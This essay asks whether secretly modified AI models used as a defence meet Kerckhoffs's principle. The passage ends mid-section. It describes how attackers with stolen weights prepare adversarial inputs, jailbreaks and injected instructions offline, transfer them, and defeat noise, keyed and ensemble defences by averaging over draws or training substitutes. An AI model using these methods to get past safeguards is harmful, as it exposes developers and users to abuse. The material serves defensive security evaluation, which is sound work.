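# Secret model modifications as a defence, and Kerckhoffs's principle

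## The principle, and the attack that secret variants are meant to stop

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Security engineers have long applied it to software as well as ciphers, and it now bears on how developers defend AI models. What an AI model does depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. If a thief copies a developer's weights, or the developer publishes them, anyone who has them can prepare inputs that make the model misbehave and send them to the developer's public service. The developer can respond by serving a slightly different model without disclosing the difference, so that those inputs work less well. People disagree about whether that hidden difference is a legitimate secret, like a cryptographic key, or a protection that lasts only until somebody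 discovers it.

### What Kerckhoffs asked for

The rule dates from January 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born teacher of German in Paris, set out in *La cryptographie militaire* what the French army should demand of a cipher. He began by observing that a few people who exchange letters for a short while can use almost any ingenious trick, but army commanders have to share one method indefinitely, cannot agree on a new one whenever they like, and must never carry an object or a paper that would help the enemy read their dispatches.

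Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. Four are that it must be unbreakable in practice if not in mathematics, work over the telegraph, be portable enough for one person to operate, and be easy to use. The other two shaped modern cryptography. One is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The other is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they wish.

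By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the physical part of a system, its tables, codebooks and machines, as distinct from the key. If many officers carry a codebook, the enemy can capture it in any engagement where one of them fights, so his objection did not depend on suspecting anyone of treason. He cited a case from Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs also rejected a cipher he otherwise admired, an Austrian colonel's rotating metal grille, because the grille itself had to stay hidden even though its owner could vary it endlessly.

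Kerckhoffs rejected the view, held by some officers of his day, that a weak cipher was good enough because orders go stale within three or four hours and the army could always change the key. A besieged commander's message stays valuable for much longer, and once the enemy has broken one dispatch, he can immediately read every later one in the same key. Kerckhoffs wrote that changing keys at will was essential, but that it was also a deceptive advantage, which an army should not count on through a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to their reissue of an English translation, observe that the second requirement gets all the publicity while people often forget the clause about replacing the key.

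He also wanted the army to teach its method openly in its schools and let neighbouring countries copy it, because only officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give keys away. Bellovin and Bush made a related case for computer security in a 2002 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. They argued that open analysis exposes weaknesses that the original designers did not think of.

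### The enemy knows the system

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave the principle its mathematical form in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, described a cipher as a whole family of operations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, any of which turns a message M into a cryptogram E:

E = Tᵢ M

The system is the whole family of operations, and the key is the number i, which picks out the one in use. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the entire family and the probability of each key, but not i. In a simple substitution cipher, for example, the system is the rule "replace each letter by another letter", and the key is one of the 26! (roughly 4 × 10²⁶) possible scrambled alphabets. The system's secrecy comes only from the other keys the sender might have chosen. A family with one member therefore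 has no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system also knows which operation is in use.

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows which system is in use. Real enemies often don't, but he defended the assumption in two ways. First, it is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a sender must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. Second, ignorance of the system can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, he can treat the type as the first part of the key and the particular setting as the second. This kind of ignorance may add little security. Three equally likely types of similar size multiply the possibilities by three, whereas the scrambled alphabet multiplied them by 4 × 10²⁶.

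A key in this sense is a small secret that its owner can replace easily, that an enemy cannot work out from the system's behaviour, and that has too many possible values to guess. A hidden change to a model must meet all three conditions to count as a key. Security through obscurity means relying on the enemy not knowing how a system works. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists it as a weakness. GCVE's *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, a public copy of the catalogue entry, defines it as a protection that an attacker can defeat by knowing its algorithms or "key data". Taken literally, this definition covers every cipher, since any cipher fails once the enemy has the key. The practical difference is that the owner of a cipher can then pick a new key, while an owner who relied on obscurity has to design and distribute a new system.

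Few security engineers think obscurity is worthless. The same entry accepts it as a small part of a layered defence, because it makes more work for the attacker, but calls it a significant risk as the main protection. Gene Spafford takes a similar view in *Security Through Obscurity*, a post for CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre. Spafford, who accepts some of the blame for popularising the slogan against obscurity, calls a hidden algorithm brittle because little protection remains once an enemy discovers it, and an enemy who keeps quiet about the discovery can exploit it for a long time. He adds that hiding things still makes more work for attackers, and the probing needed to get past it may give them away. In a comment under the post, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave a reason to prefer keys, which is that anyone can calculate the odds of guessing a randomly chosen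 key, but there is "no hope" of calculating the odds that an adversary will guess an algorithm.

### The attack

The attacker has the weights of a base model, which were either stolen or published. He runs the model on his own computers. This gives him white-box access, meaning he can inspect every weight, follow the computation from input to output, and measure how each small change to an input affects the result. He uses these measurements to compute an input that makes the model misbehave. This work happens offline, so the developer's service has no queries to log, limit or block. He sends the input to the deployed model only after it works on his copy.

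What counts as misbehaviour depends on the model. For image classifiers, the standard case is the adversarial example, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes as an ordinary input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. For language models, it may be a jailbreak, a prompt that draws out harmful material the developer trained the model to refuse. It may also be an injected instruction, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page or e-mail so that a model reading it for someone else does what the attacker wants.

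If the deployed model is the base model, the input should work on it about as well as it did offline, unless a separate filter catches it. A developer can instead deploy a secret variant, a version of the base model whose weights the developer has changed without disclosing how. The attacker then still has white-box access to the base model, but not to the model he wants to attack.

How much the attacker can still do depends on what access he has left. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box access, where the attacker can send queries and read the answers, from no-box access, where he gets no feedback. It studies an attacker who has the base weights and knows that the target descends from them, but who has no-box access to the target and doesn't know the data or procedure that produced it. Most real attackers are much less restricted, because a public chatbot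 answers anyone who writes to it and they could adjust their inputs to its replies. A defence that fails in the no-box setting would hardly do better against them.

### Why the inputs carry over

The stolen copy would be of little use against a changed model if inputs that fool one model fooled no other. Researchers found early on that they do. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) is worth quoting for, reported

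 that a relatively large fraction of the images made to fool one classifier also fooled networks trained from scratch with other settings, and even networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the result to quite different kinds of model and then to commercial services. With 800 queries to each service, inputs prepared on a substitute model made Amazon's classifier err 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

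Researchers have offered several explanations for why attacks carry over between models. Goodfellow and colleagues think neural networks are vulnerable because they respond largely linearly to their inputs, and that this also explains the carry-over. Another explanation concerns the boundary a classifier draws between inputs it labels differently. According to work summarised in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the distance from an input to one model's boundary is on average larger than the gap between two models' boundaries in the same direction. A push that takes an input well past the first boundary will therefore often take it past the second. A later survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), still called the reasons unknown, but pointed to evidence that the weakness comes from patterns in the training data, which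 any model trained on that data would pick up.

For language models, the best predictor of whether an attack transfers seems to be similarity. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) on 20 open models. They scored two models as similar when both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. The more similar the pair, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. To test the link beyond correlation, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which made the two more similar. Jailbreaks prepared on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. They still call transfer inconsistent and hard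 to predict in general. The link between similarity and transfer is a problem for the defender, because a secret variant starts as a copy of the base model and has to be made different from it.

Whether an attack carries over to another model also depends on the attacker's aim. In image classification, according to the 2020 survey, inputs meant to cause any error carry over easily, while inputs meant to produce one chosen wrong label rarely produce that label on another model. By analogy, an injected instruction that must trigger one exact action may carry over less well than a jailbreak that succeeds with any harmful answer.

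### The transfer rate

The transfer rate is the share of attacks that succeed on one model and also succeed on another:

transfer rate from A to B = (inputs that succeed on both A and B) ÷ (inputs that succeed on A)

Suppose an attacker prepares 200 inputs on the base model A, tests them offline and finds that 120 work. He sends those 120 to the secret variant B, and 30 work there. The transfer rate is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%.

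Not all published figures use this denominator. Tan and colleagues divide by every input the attacker prepared, including those that failed on the base model, which in the example gives 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Their figure equals the transfer rate multiplied by the success rate on the base model (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15), so it can be low simply because the attack was weak on the base model. The 25% is closer to the success rate the developer would see on its service, since testing on the stolen copy takes little effort and a sensible attacker would discard the failures first.

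A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack's measured success rate also depends on how many answers are drawn. Angell and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and judged success by the most harmful one. A prompt that works one time in five will work at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so two experiments on the same pair of models can report very different rates.

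The case for secret variants rests on lowering this number. From the defender's side, as *Adversarial Examples* puts it, hindering transfer would stop every attacker who needs white-box access and has to rely on carry-over to reach the real target. Developers have three main ways to attempt it:

- In hidden fine-tuning, the developer trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights, and does not disclose the data or the procedure.
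- In weight perturbation, the developer changes the weights directly, for instance by adding random noise, without further training.
- With one variant per customer, the developer serves each customer a differently changed model, so that an attack prepared on one customer's copy may fail on another's.

### Key or obscurity

On one account, the secret change works as a key. The developer can announce the method, such as adding random noise of a stated size to a known base model, and hide only which noise it drew. The defence therefore doesn't require the attacker to be ignorant of how the system works. In Shannon's terms, the method is the family of operations and the particular draw is the index i. A large model has billions of weights, so the number of possible draws is enormous. If a variant leaks, the developer makes another from the same base model, and the attacker has to start again.

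The opposing view is that a secret change to the model is obscurity. A variant is an entire model that has to be stored on the developer's servers, much as officers had to carry the codebook, and whoever stole the base weights may be able to steal the variant too. Every user can also observe its behaviour. If most inputs that work on the base model still work after most changes of that kind, an attacker doesn't need to identify the exact change, and the number of possible variants overstates the protection. Tan and colleagues describe an attacker who prepares by fine-tuning his own copies of the base model and looking for inputs that work on all of them.

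## When a hidden change counts as a key

Most published defences against adversarial examples failed soon after publication, and their designers had often tried only standard attacks. In response, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) set out guidelines that apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. It argues that a developer can't reasonably expect to keep a defence's algorithm secret, even from attackers who can only send queries. Designers should therefore test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. The guidelines do let a defender keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if the defender can justify it.

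### Replaceable, non-extractable, unguessable

Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret modification, both familiar from the definition of a key. It must be easy to replace, with an efficient procedure for generating a new one, and non-extractable, so that someone who queries the system learns nothing about it.

Some defences draw fresh random numbers each time the model handles an input. The attacker can't know the next draw, and the defence satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle as long as he knows the distribution. A developer could instead draw one random vector and add it to the classifier's output every time. This secret is quick to replace but easy to discover, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract that from what he sees to recover the vector. A secret variant is like the fixed vector in that the developer makes the change once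 and every later answer depends on it. This similarity doesn't determine how much those answers reveal about the change.

A key must also be infeasible to guess, which neither requirement ensures. If a secret has only ten possible values, an attacker can try them all, even if the system's answers leak nothing about it. For anyone to check this condition, the developer has to disclose the possible values.

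AI-Guardian, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2023, assumes that the attacker has the classifier but lacks the mask and pattern that the server applies to each image, and a secret reshuffling of the labels. Its designers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get these secrets. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all three from the classifier and ordinary queries, and reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. He also objected that the designers had never defined the set of possible secrets and had told users to "try different patterns". Without a defined set, nobody can calculate the odds of guessing a secret, and there is no mechanical way to draw a new one.

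Felten objected to hidden algorithms because nobody can count the other choices their designer might have made. This objection applies to some secret model variants more than others. A developer who adds random noise of a stated size can describe the distribution and draw from it again. Hidden fine-tuning is harder to assess, because the secret consists partly of a person's choices about data and procedure, and nobody can count the alternatives.

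### Image classifiers with a secret key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first defence of this kind to follow cryptographic principles. They rearranged the pixels of every image in the same secret order, both when training the classifier and when using it. The order is the key, and everything else is public. Their attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can see the label the classifier gives any image he submits, but can't see the key or anything that happens inside the system.

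They tested it on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and of clothing, each with 784 pixels. The pixels can be ordered in 784! ways, which makes a key of roughly 6,400 bits. On the digits, standard attacks raised an ordinary classifier's error rate from about 1% to between 92% and 100%. Under the same attacks, the keyed classifier's error rate stayed between 9% and 18% on the digits and between 12% and 28% on the clothing. The keyed classifier was slightly less accurate on normal images, where errors rose from 1% to at most 3% on the digits and from about 8% to about 11% on the clothing.

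Taran and colleagues conceded that an attacker who saw the rearranged image that the secret step produced could easily discover the key. They therefore assumed that the classifier would run on a protected server or chip, and they wanted a separate key for each device.

The method worked poorly on realistic pictures. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, report that a classifier trained this way reached only 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 10% on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Scattering pixels across the whole image destroys the spatial patterns that a classifier relies on. AprilPyone and Kiya instead cut each image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, left the blocks in place, and scrambled the contents of every block in the same key-dependent way.

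A block holds 48 numbers, one for each of the three colours in each of its 16 pixels. AprilPyone and Kiya tried three ways of scrambling them. Pixel shuffling changes their order, bit flipping inverts half of them (so that light becomes dark), and encryption passes half of them through a cipher. AprilPyone and Kiya assumed a stronger attacker than Taran and colleagues did, one who has the weights and the algorithm but not the key. A thief would be in this position after stealing the model from a developer who stored the key elsewhere. To change the key, the developer has to retrain the model.

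The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The key sizes are calculated from their formulas for the number of keys. The attack in the fourth column is standard and requires access to the weights.

| Classifier | Key size | Accuracy on normal images | Attack success without the key | Attack success after a search for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 95.45% | 100% | not applicable |
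| Pixel shuffling | 203 bits | 91.84% | 3.30% | 3.70% |
| Bit flipping | 45 bits | 93.41% | 4.64% | 77.76% |
| Encryption | 45 bits | 92.30% | 1.96% | 3.27% |

On ImageNet, the three versions were about 72% accurate, compared with 73.7% for the undefended model, and no attack succeeded more than 7% of the time.

These results looked excellent, but key size turned out to be a poor guide to security. Bit flipping and encryption have the same number of keys, but the search broke only bit flipping. The search improved a guess step by step, using the stolen classifier's accuracy to measure progress, which can only work if a partly correct key is partly useful. In a good cipher, a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish, so a codebreaker can't tell that the guess was close. With 16 × 16 blocks, bit flipping has a key of about 763 bits, yet the standard attack succeeded 99% of the time without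 searching for the key.

Two years later Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, defeated the pixel-shuffling version as well. Their attacker had the weights, the training data and full knowledge of the method, as AprilPyone and Kiya had allowed. Instead of looking for the key, he trained a substitute for the secret step and used it to compute his inputs, which reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. Attacks transferred from other models had left accuracy at 69% on one standard measure, so testing with those alone would have made the defence look effective. Taran and colleagues had considered a "bypass" of this sort for their own scheme and thought it impossible for someone who couldn't see inside the system.

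A 203-bit key is far too long to guess, but it made no difference because the attacker never needed it. This matters for secret variants because the attacker can use the base model as a substitute instead of training one. His success depends on how good a substitute it is. However, he doesn't have the weights of the model he is attacking, as the attacker in these experiments did.

Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence, in which a 64-bit key controls how a small neural network re-encodes each image before classification. The right key gave about 93% accuracy, while 100,000 random keys averaged about 30% and the best of them reached 57%. Their bypass attack brought accuracy down to 35% under one standard limit on how far an attacker may alter the image, and to 61% under another. Attacks prepared on 23 other models did almost as well under the first limit, leaving 37%, but took about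 a hundred times the computation of a standard test. An undefended classifier gets almost nothing right under such attacks, so the key did make attacks harder. Rusu and colleagues claimed only that the defence "hinders" attacks, and it adds about as much computation per image as running a large classifier.

All of these experiments used small images and a clear definition of a successful attack, advantages that researchers don't have with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field now studies problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve than the image problems it had already failed to solve. A keyed defence's success on CIFAR-10 would therefore be weak evidence that a similar defence would protect a chatbot.

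### How many bits a secret variant is worth

A cryptographic key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right. Counting the possible variants of a model in the same way overstates the protection from keeping the variant secret, because an attacker only needs an input that works on it. The chance that an input that works on the base model also works on the variant is the transfer rate.

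This suggests a fairer measure. Let t be the transfer rate, and suppose that attempts succeed or fail independently. Then:

average tries per success = 1/t

value of the secret in bits = log₂(1/t)

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

The figures below are illustrative arithmetic and don't come from any experiment.

| Transfer rate | Average tries per success | Value in bits | Chance of success within ten tries |
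|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.5 | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 5 | 2.3 | 89% |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 | 10% |
| 1 in 65,536 | 65,536 | 16 | 0.015% |
| 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | effectively zero |

A developer who cuts the transfer rate from 100% to 20% stops four attacks in five. That amounts to about 2.3 bits of security, compared with 128 for an ordinary encryption key, and each further halving of the transfer rate adds one bit. On this measure, no plausible change to a model that still has to do the same job provides nearly as much security as a cryptographic key.

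Weak secrets can still be useful if the defender limits the number of guesses. A four-digit PIN has only about 13 bits of entropy, and a computer could try all 10,000 PINs almost instantly. It protects a bank card because the bank blocks the card after about three wrong entries, so a thief has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. If 20% of attacks transfer to a secret variant, three tries would succeed 49% of the time, so the same limit would protect the variant much less, though it would still help.

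Suppose the developer notices a failed attack with probability d and bans the account. Each try then ends in one of three ways. It succeeds, with probability t; it fails and brings a ban, with probability (1 − t)d; or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is

t ÷ (t + (1 − t)d)

With t = 20% and d = 50%, this comes to 33%. With t = 70% it is 82%. Without a secret variant, t is 100%, so the first try succeeds and the developer has no failed attempt to notice. The secret and the monitoring depend on each other because the secret causes the failures that the monitoring can detect. How much a detected failure costs the attacker depends mostly on the price of a new account. At t = 20%, an attacker with five accounts would succeed with at least one of them 87% of the time, unless the developer could link the accounts.

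The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. Inputs that the attacker prepared in the same way may all fail for the same reason. If either all of them work on the variant or none do, an attacker with ten tries succeeds 20% of the time, not 89%. But an attacker who can read the model's replies can learn from each failure, and one who prepares inputs against several altered copies of the base model, as Tan and colleagues describe, starts with inputs that transfer more often than average.

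The number of tries also depends on the kind of attack. An attacker who wants a single harmful answer from a chatbot can keep asking, but one who sends an injected instruction by e-mail may get only one chance per victim and no reply. With a transfer rate of 20%, four out of five of these e-mail attacks fail, but if the attacker can send the e-mail to a thousand people, about two hundred attacks still succeed.

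### Address-space randomisation

Address-space randomisation is a well-established example from ordinary software of a small secret that differs from machine to machine. Many attacks overfill a region of memory to divert a program to code at an address the attacker supplies, so the attacker needs to know where that code is. Randomisation moves the main parts of a program to random positions in memory when it starts. An exploit with a fixed address then fails on most machines, even though they all run the same software with the same flaw. The method is public but the positions are secret, and the system chooses new ones when the program restarts.

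The method therefore meets Kerckhoffs's principle in form. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed that this gives little protection when the secret is small. They attacked Apache, a widely used web server, on a 32-bit Linux machine with this protection. The current version of Apache had no known flaw of the right type, so they inserted one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on. Earlier attack techniques would have required guessing between 25 and 40 bits of random position. Theirs used information that the program left in memory, so it required guessing only 16.

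Sixteen bits allow 65,536 positions, and a search through them takes 32,768 guesses on average. The attack took 216 seconds on average, at about 150 guesses a second. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, but the server started another with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out positions one by one. Finding the right position let the attacker calculate every other address in the same area of memory. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines the protection did little more than slow the spread of worms slightly.

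They found that changing the secret more often hardly helps. If the layout stays fixed, every wrong guess rules out one position, and the attacker finds the right one after trying about half of them. If the system picks a new layout after every guess, he can't rule anything out and needs 65,536 tries on average. This only doubles his work, which is equivalent to one extra bit, and no faster schedule can add more. Replacing a secret variant has a similar limit. A new variant every morning would make the attacker find out again which of his inputs work, but if one in five gets through today, about one in five will get through tomorrow. Replacement matters when the secret has leaked, but it doesn't make a weak secret strong.

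Responding to the attack was also hard. An administrator could easily notice thousands of crashes, but taking the server offline would help the attacker by denying service to everyone else, and leaving it running would let him finish. A company that serves an AI model can respond more easily, since it can usually ban one account without interrupting the others.

A larger secret did help. Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit machines, whose much larger address space leaves room for many more random bits. They cited earlier work that found 32 bits of address space were too few to prevent guessing, but 64 were enough if wrong guesses caused a delay. Engineers kept using the method, and more than a decade later a white paper devoted to its flaws, *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLR's Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (2016), still ranked it among the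 most effective protections against memory errors.

The randomness was small on 32-bit machines because varying more of the address would have left too little room for large blocks of memory, or put data where the hardware couldn't map it properly. Model quality similarly limits a developer of secret variants. A program does the same thing wherever it sits in memory, but a model whose weights change too much stops giving good answers.

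## Random changes to the weights

The simplest weight perturbation adds a small random number to every weight of the base model. These numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), whose standard deviation σ sets the typical size of each change.

### Fixed noise and redrawn noise

A developer can draw the noise once, add it to the weights and serve that copy to everyone while keeping the draw secret. Alternatively, the server can draw new noise for each request and discard it after one answer. The developer can then publish the noise distribution, because each draw is gone before an attacker could use it.

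Fixed noise easily passes two of the three tests for a key, because drawing new noise takes seconds and nobody can guess the values. It is less clear whether users can extract it. The noise is spread through the whole model, unlike the fixed output vector that Carlini and colleagues rejected, so an attacker can't recover it by simple subtraction.

Redrawn noise passes all three tests, and a thief who breaks into the server finds no lasting secret to steal. But every request goes to a model that nobody has tested, whereas a developer can test a fixed copy before releasing it. Redrawing the noise would also be awkward for a large language model, because servers normally run many users' requests through one copy of the weights at the same time.

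### Why random noise rarely stops an attack

Suppose the attacker scores each input by its loss L, a number that falls as the model gets closer to doing what he wants. For a jailbreak, L might measure how unlikely the model is to begin a harmful answer. The attack works when L is below some threshold, and the margin m is how far below the threshold it gets on the base model. Call the base weights θ and the noise ε. If the noise is small, it changes the loss by approximately

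L(θ + ε) − L(θ) ≈ ∇θL · ε

The gradient ∇θL lists how strongly the loss responds to each weight. The dot means that each response is multiplied by the noise on that weight and the results are added up. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so these terms mostly cancel. Their sum is also Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

s = σ‖∇θL‖

where ‖∇θL‖, the length of the gradient, is the square root of the sum of the squared responses. The attack fails only if the noise raises the loss by more than m, so

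transfer rate ≈ Φ(m ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z.

Random noise is as likely to help an attack as to hinder it, and an attack that works on the base model starts with a positive margin, so this transfer rate can't be lower than 50%. If each bit of security halves the transfer rate, then as long as the approximation holds, random noise adds at most one bit, however much of it the developer uses. For the same reason, some inputs that narrowly failed on the base model will work on the noisy copy.

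Random noise has little effect on the loss for its size because it isn't aimed in any particular direction. In a model with d weights, a change along the gradient would move the loss about √d times as far as a typical random change of the same size, or about 32,000 times as far with a billion weights. A developer who wants copies to have different weaknesses therefore gains far more from choosing the direction of the change than from making it larger.

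The developer could still add more noise, but the formula also applies to ordinary work. If L is the loss on a question the model answers correctly, then m is the margin by which it gets the answer right, and noise can push the loss over the threshold in the same way, making the answer wrong. The table uses invented margins and assumes a gradient of length 100 throughout.

| Noise σ | Spread s | Attack with margin 0.2 still works | Attack with margin 0.6 still works | Ordinary answer with margin 0.8 stays right |
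|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 97.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 59.9% | 77.3% | 84.1% |

The largest noise in the table stops four in ten of the weaker attacks. It also makes the model wrong on 16% of questions like the one in the last column, which it used to get right. The attacker can respond by working on his input for longer on his own computers before he sends it. If this raises his margin from 0.2 to 0.6, his success rate goes back up to 77%.

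Noise would be a good defence if attacks had much smaller margins than ordinary answers, relative to the length of their gradients. Some attacks probably do, because an attacker who stops as soon as his input works leaves little margin. But an attacker who knows roughly how large the noise is can make his own noisy copies of the base model and keep only the inputs that work on most of them.

This is a first-order argument, which treats the loss as linear near the base weights. With larger noise, the curvature of the loss matters, and the average effect on an attack may no longer be zero. That could favour the defender if the attack depends on a delicate arrangement of the base weights. However, training has already moved the weights to where the loss on ordinary tasks is low, so large random changes will tend to make ordinary answers worse as well.

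The formula also describes one attack at a time. Fixed noise changes the loss on every input, and the changes are similar for inputs with similar gradients, so those inputs tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker whose first input fails would do better to try a different kind of attack than a close variant of the first.

### Averaging over redrawn noise

If the noise is redrawn for each request, an attacker can send the same input again and get a fresh draw. An input that works on 60% of draws will succeed at least once in three tries 93.6% of the time. If the noise is fixed, an input that failed because of the noise will keep failing, apart from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers. Fixed noise is therefore the better defence against an attacker who can retry. The advantage of redrawn noise is that no input works reliably, whereas an attacker who finds an input that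 beats a fixed copy can use it on that copy until the developer replaces it.

Redrawn noise also makes it harder to prepare the input. The attacker doesn't know which weights will process it, so he wants an input that works on most draws. Since he has the base weights and knows the noise distribution, he can make his own noisy copies and measure how a change to the input affects the loss on each. Each measurement equals the average over all possible copies plus a random error. Averaging n independent measurements shrinks the error by a factor of √n but takes n times as much computation. Four draws halve the error, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. Redrawn noise therefore multiplies the computation an attack needs but doesn't prevent it.

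*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains this averaging for networks with random weights or random internal values, and calls it "expectation over transformation". The method also works against fixed noise, since the developer's secret copy is one more draw from the same distribution.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an attacker may need very few draws. They examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, sometimes through randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Like an attacker who faces redrawn noise, their attacker knew the model and the distribution of any random numbers,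 but not the draw itself.

One of the nine defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's neurons each time it handles an image. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack that used one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten draws at every step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without changing any pixel by more than about 3%. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

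Another defence randomly resized each image and added a border before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

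Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has not become more robust if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. This rule is sensible when the attacker has stolen the weights, since he can do the extra computation offline. The increase matters more when he has to query the live service, because each query costs money and may get him noticed. Needing ten times as many queries might then make a practical attack conspicuous.

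Noise can also mislead people who test a defence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*) found that defences that inject noise often seem strong mostly because they hide gradients, and that they remain vulnerable to stronger or better-fitted attacks. Following Athalye and colleagues, researchers had begun to check new defences for five signs of hidden gradients, but Popovic and colleagues found that a defence can show none of these signs and still hide its gradients.

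### Choosing a model at random

Instead of adding noise, a developer can keep several models and pick one at random for each request. The list of models is public and only the choice is secret. The argument for this comes from game theory. In the game of matching pennies, a player who always shows heads loses to anyone who notices, while a player who chooses at random can't be beaten on average. Similarly, if an attacker can fool either of two classifiers but no single input fools both, choosing between them at random halves the attacker's success rate.

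Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated attack and defence as a game of this kind, in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. They proved that for any fixed classifier, there is a random mixture of two classifiers that does better against the best attack. They also proved that an attack designed to work on any classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. This supports the basic idea of a secret variant, but it doesn't establish how much weaker the attack will be. It also applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the target, whereas someone who has stolen the base model knows that the target is closely related to it.

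One defence tested on CIFAR-10 used a mixture of two classifiers. The first had been through adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a model learns from adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The second was trained on images that fooled the first. The system used the first classifier for 80% of requests and the second for the rest. Its accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, but its accuracy on normal images was lower, at 80% compared with 83%.

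Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this gain came from a weak test. Pinot and colleagues had used an attack that averaged over the two classifiers, and with so few models the average can point towards an input that fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack better suited to a small set of models. For one network design, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the averaging attack to 40.7% under theirs, while the adversarially trained classifier alone scored 45.7%. The mixture did worse than the single classifier in all ten comparisons on CIFAR-10, covering five network designs and two limits on the attacker.

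They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each model kept about 87% accuracy on inputs prepared against the others, so transfer between any two was low. Choosing among the three at random gave 43% accuracy under the averaging attack, but only 15% under the better-suited one. A single input could usually fool most of them, even though inputs prepared on one model rarely fooled another. Low transfer between pairs of models is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker can prepare an input on several models at once.

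Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out when a random choice helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of two models under attack. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker could fool either model, but not both with the same change. Choosing at random beats using the better model all the time if and only if

P > |η₁ − η₂|

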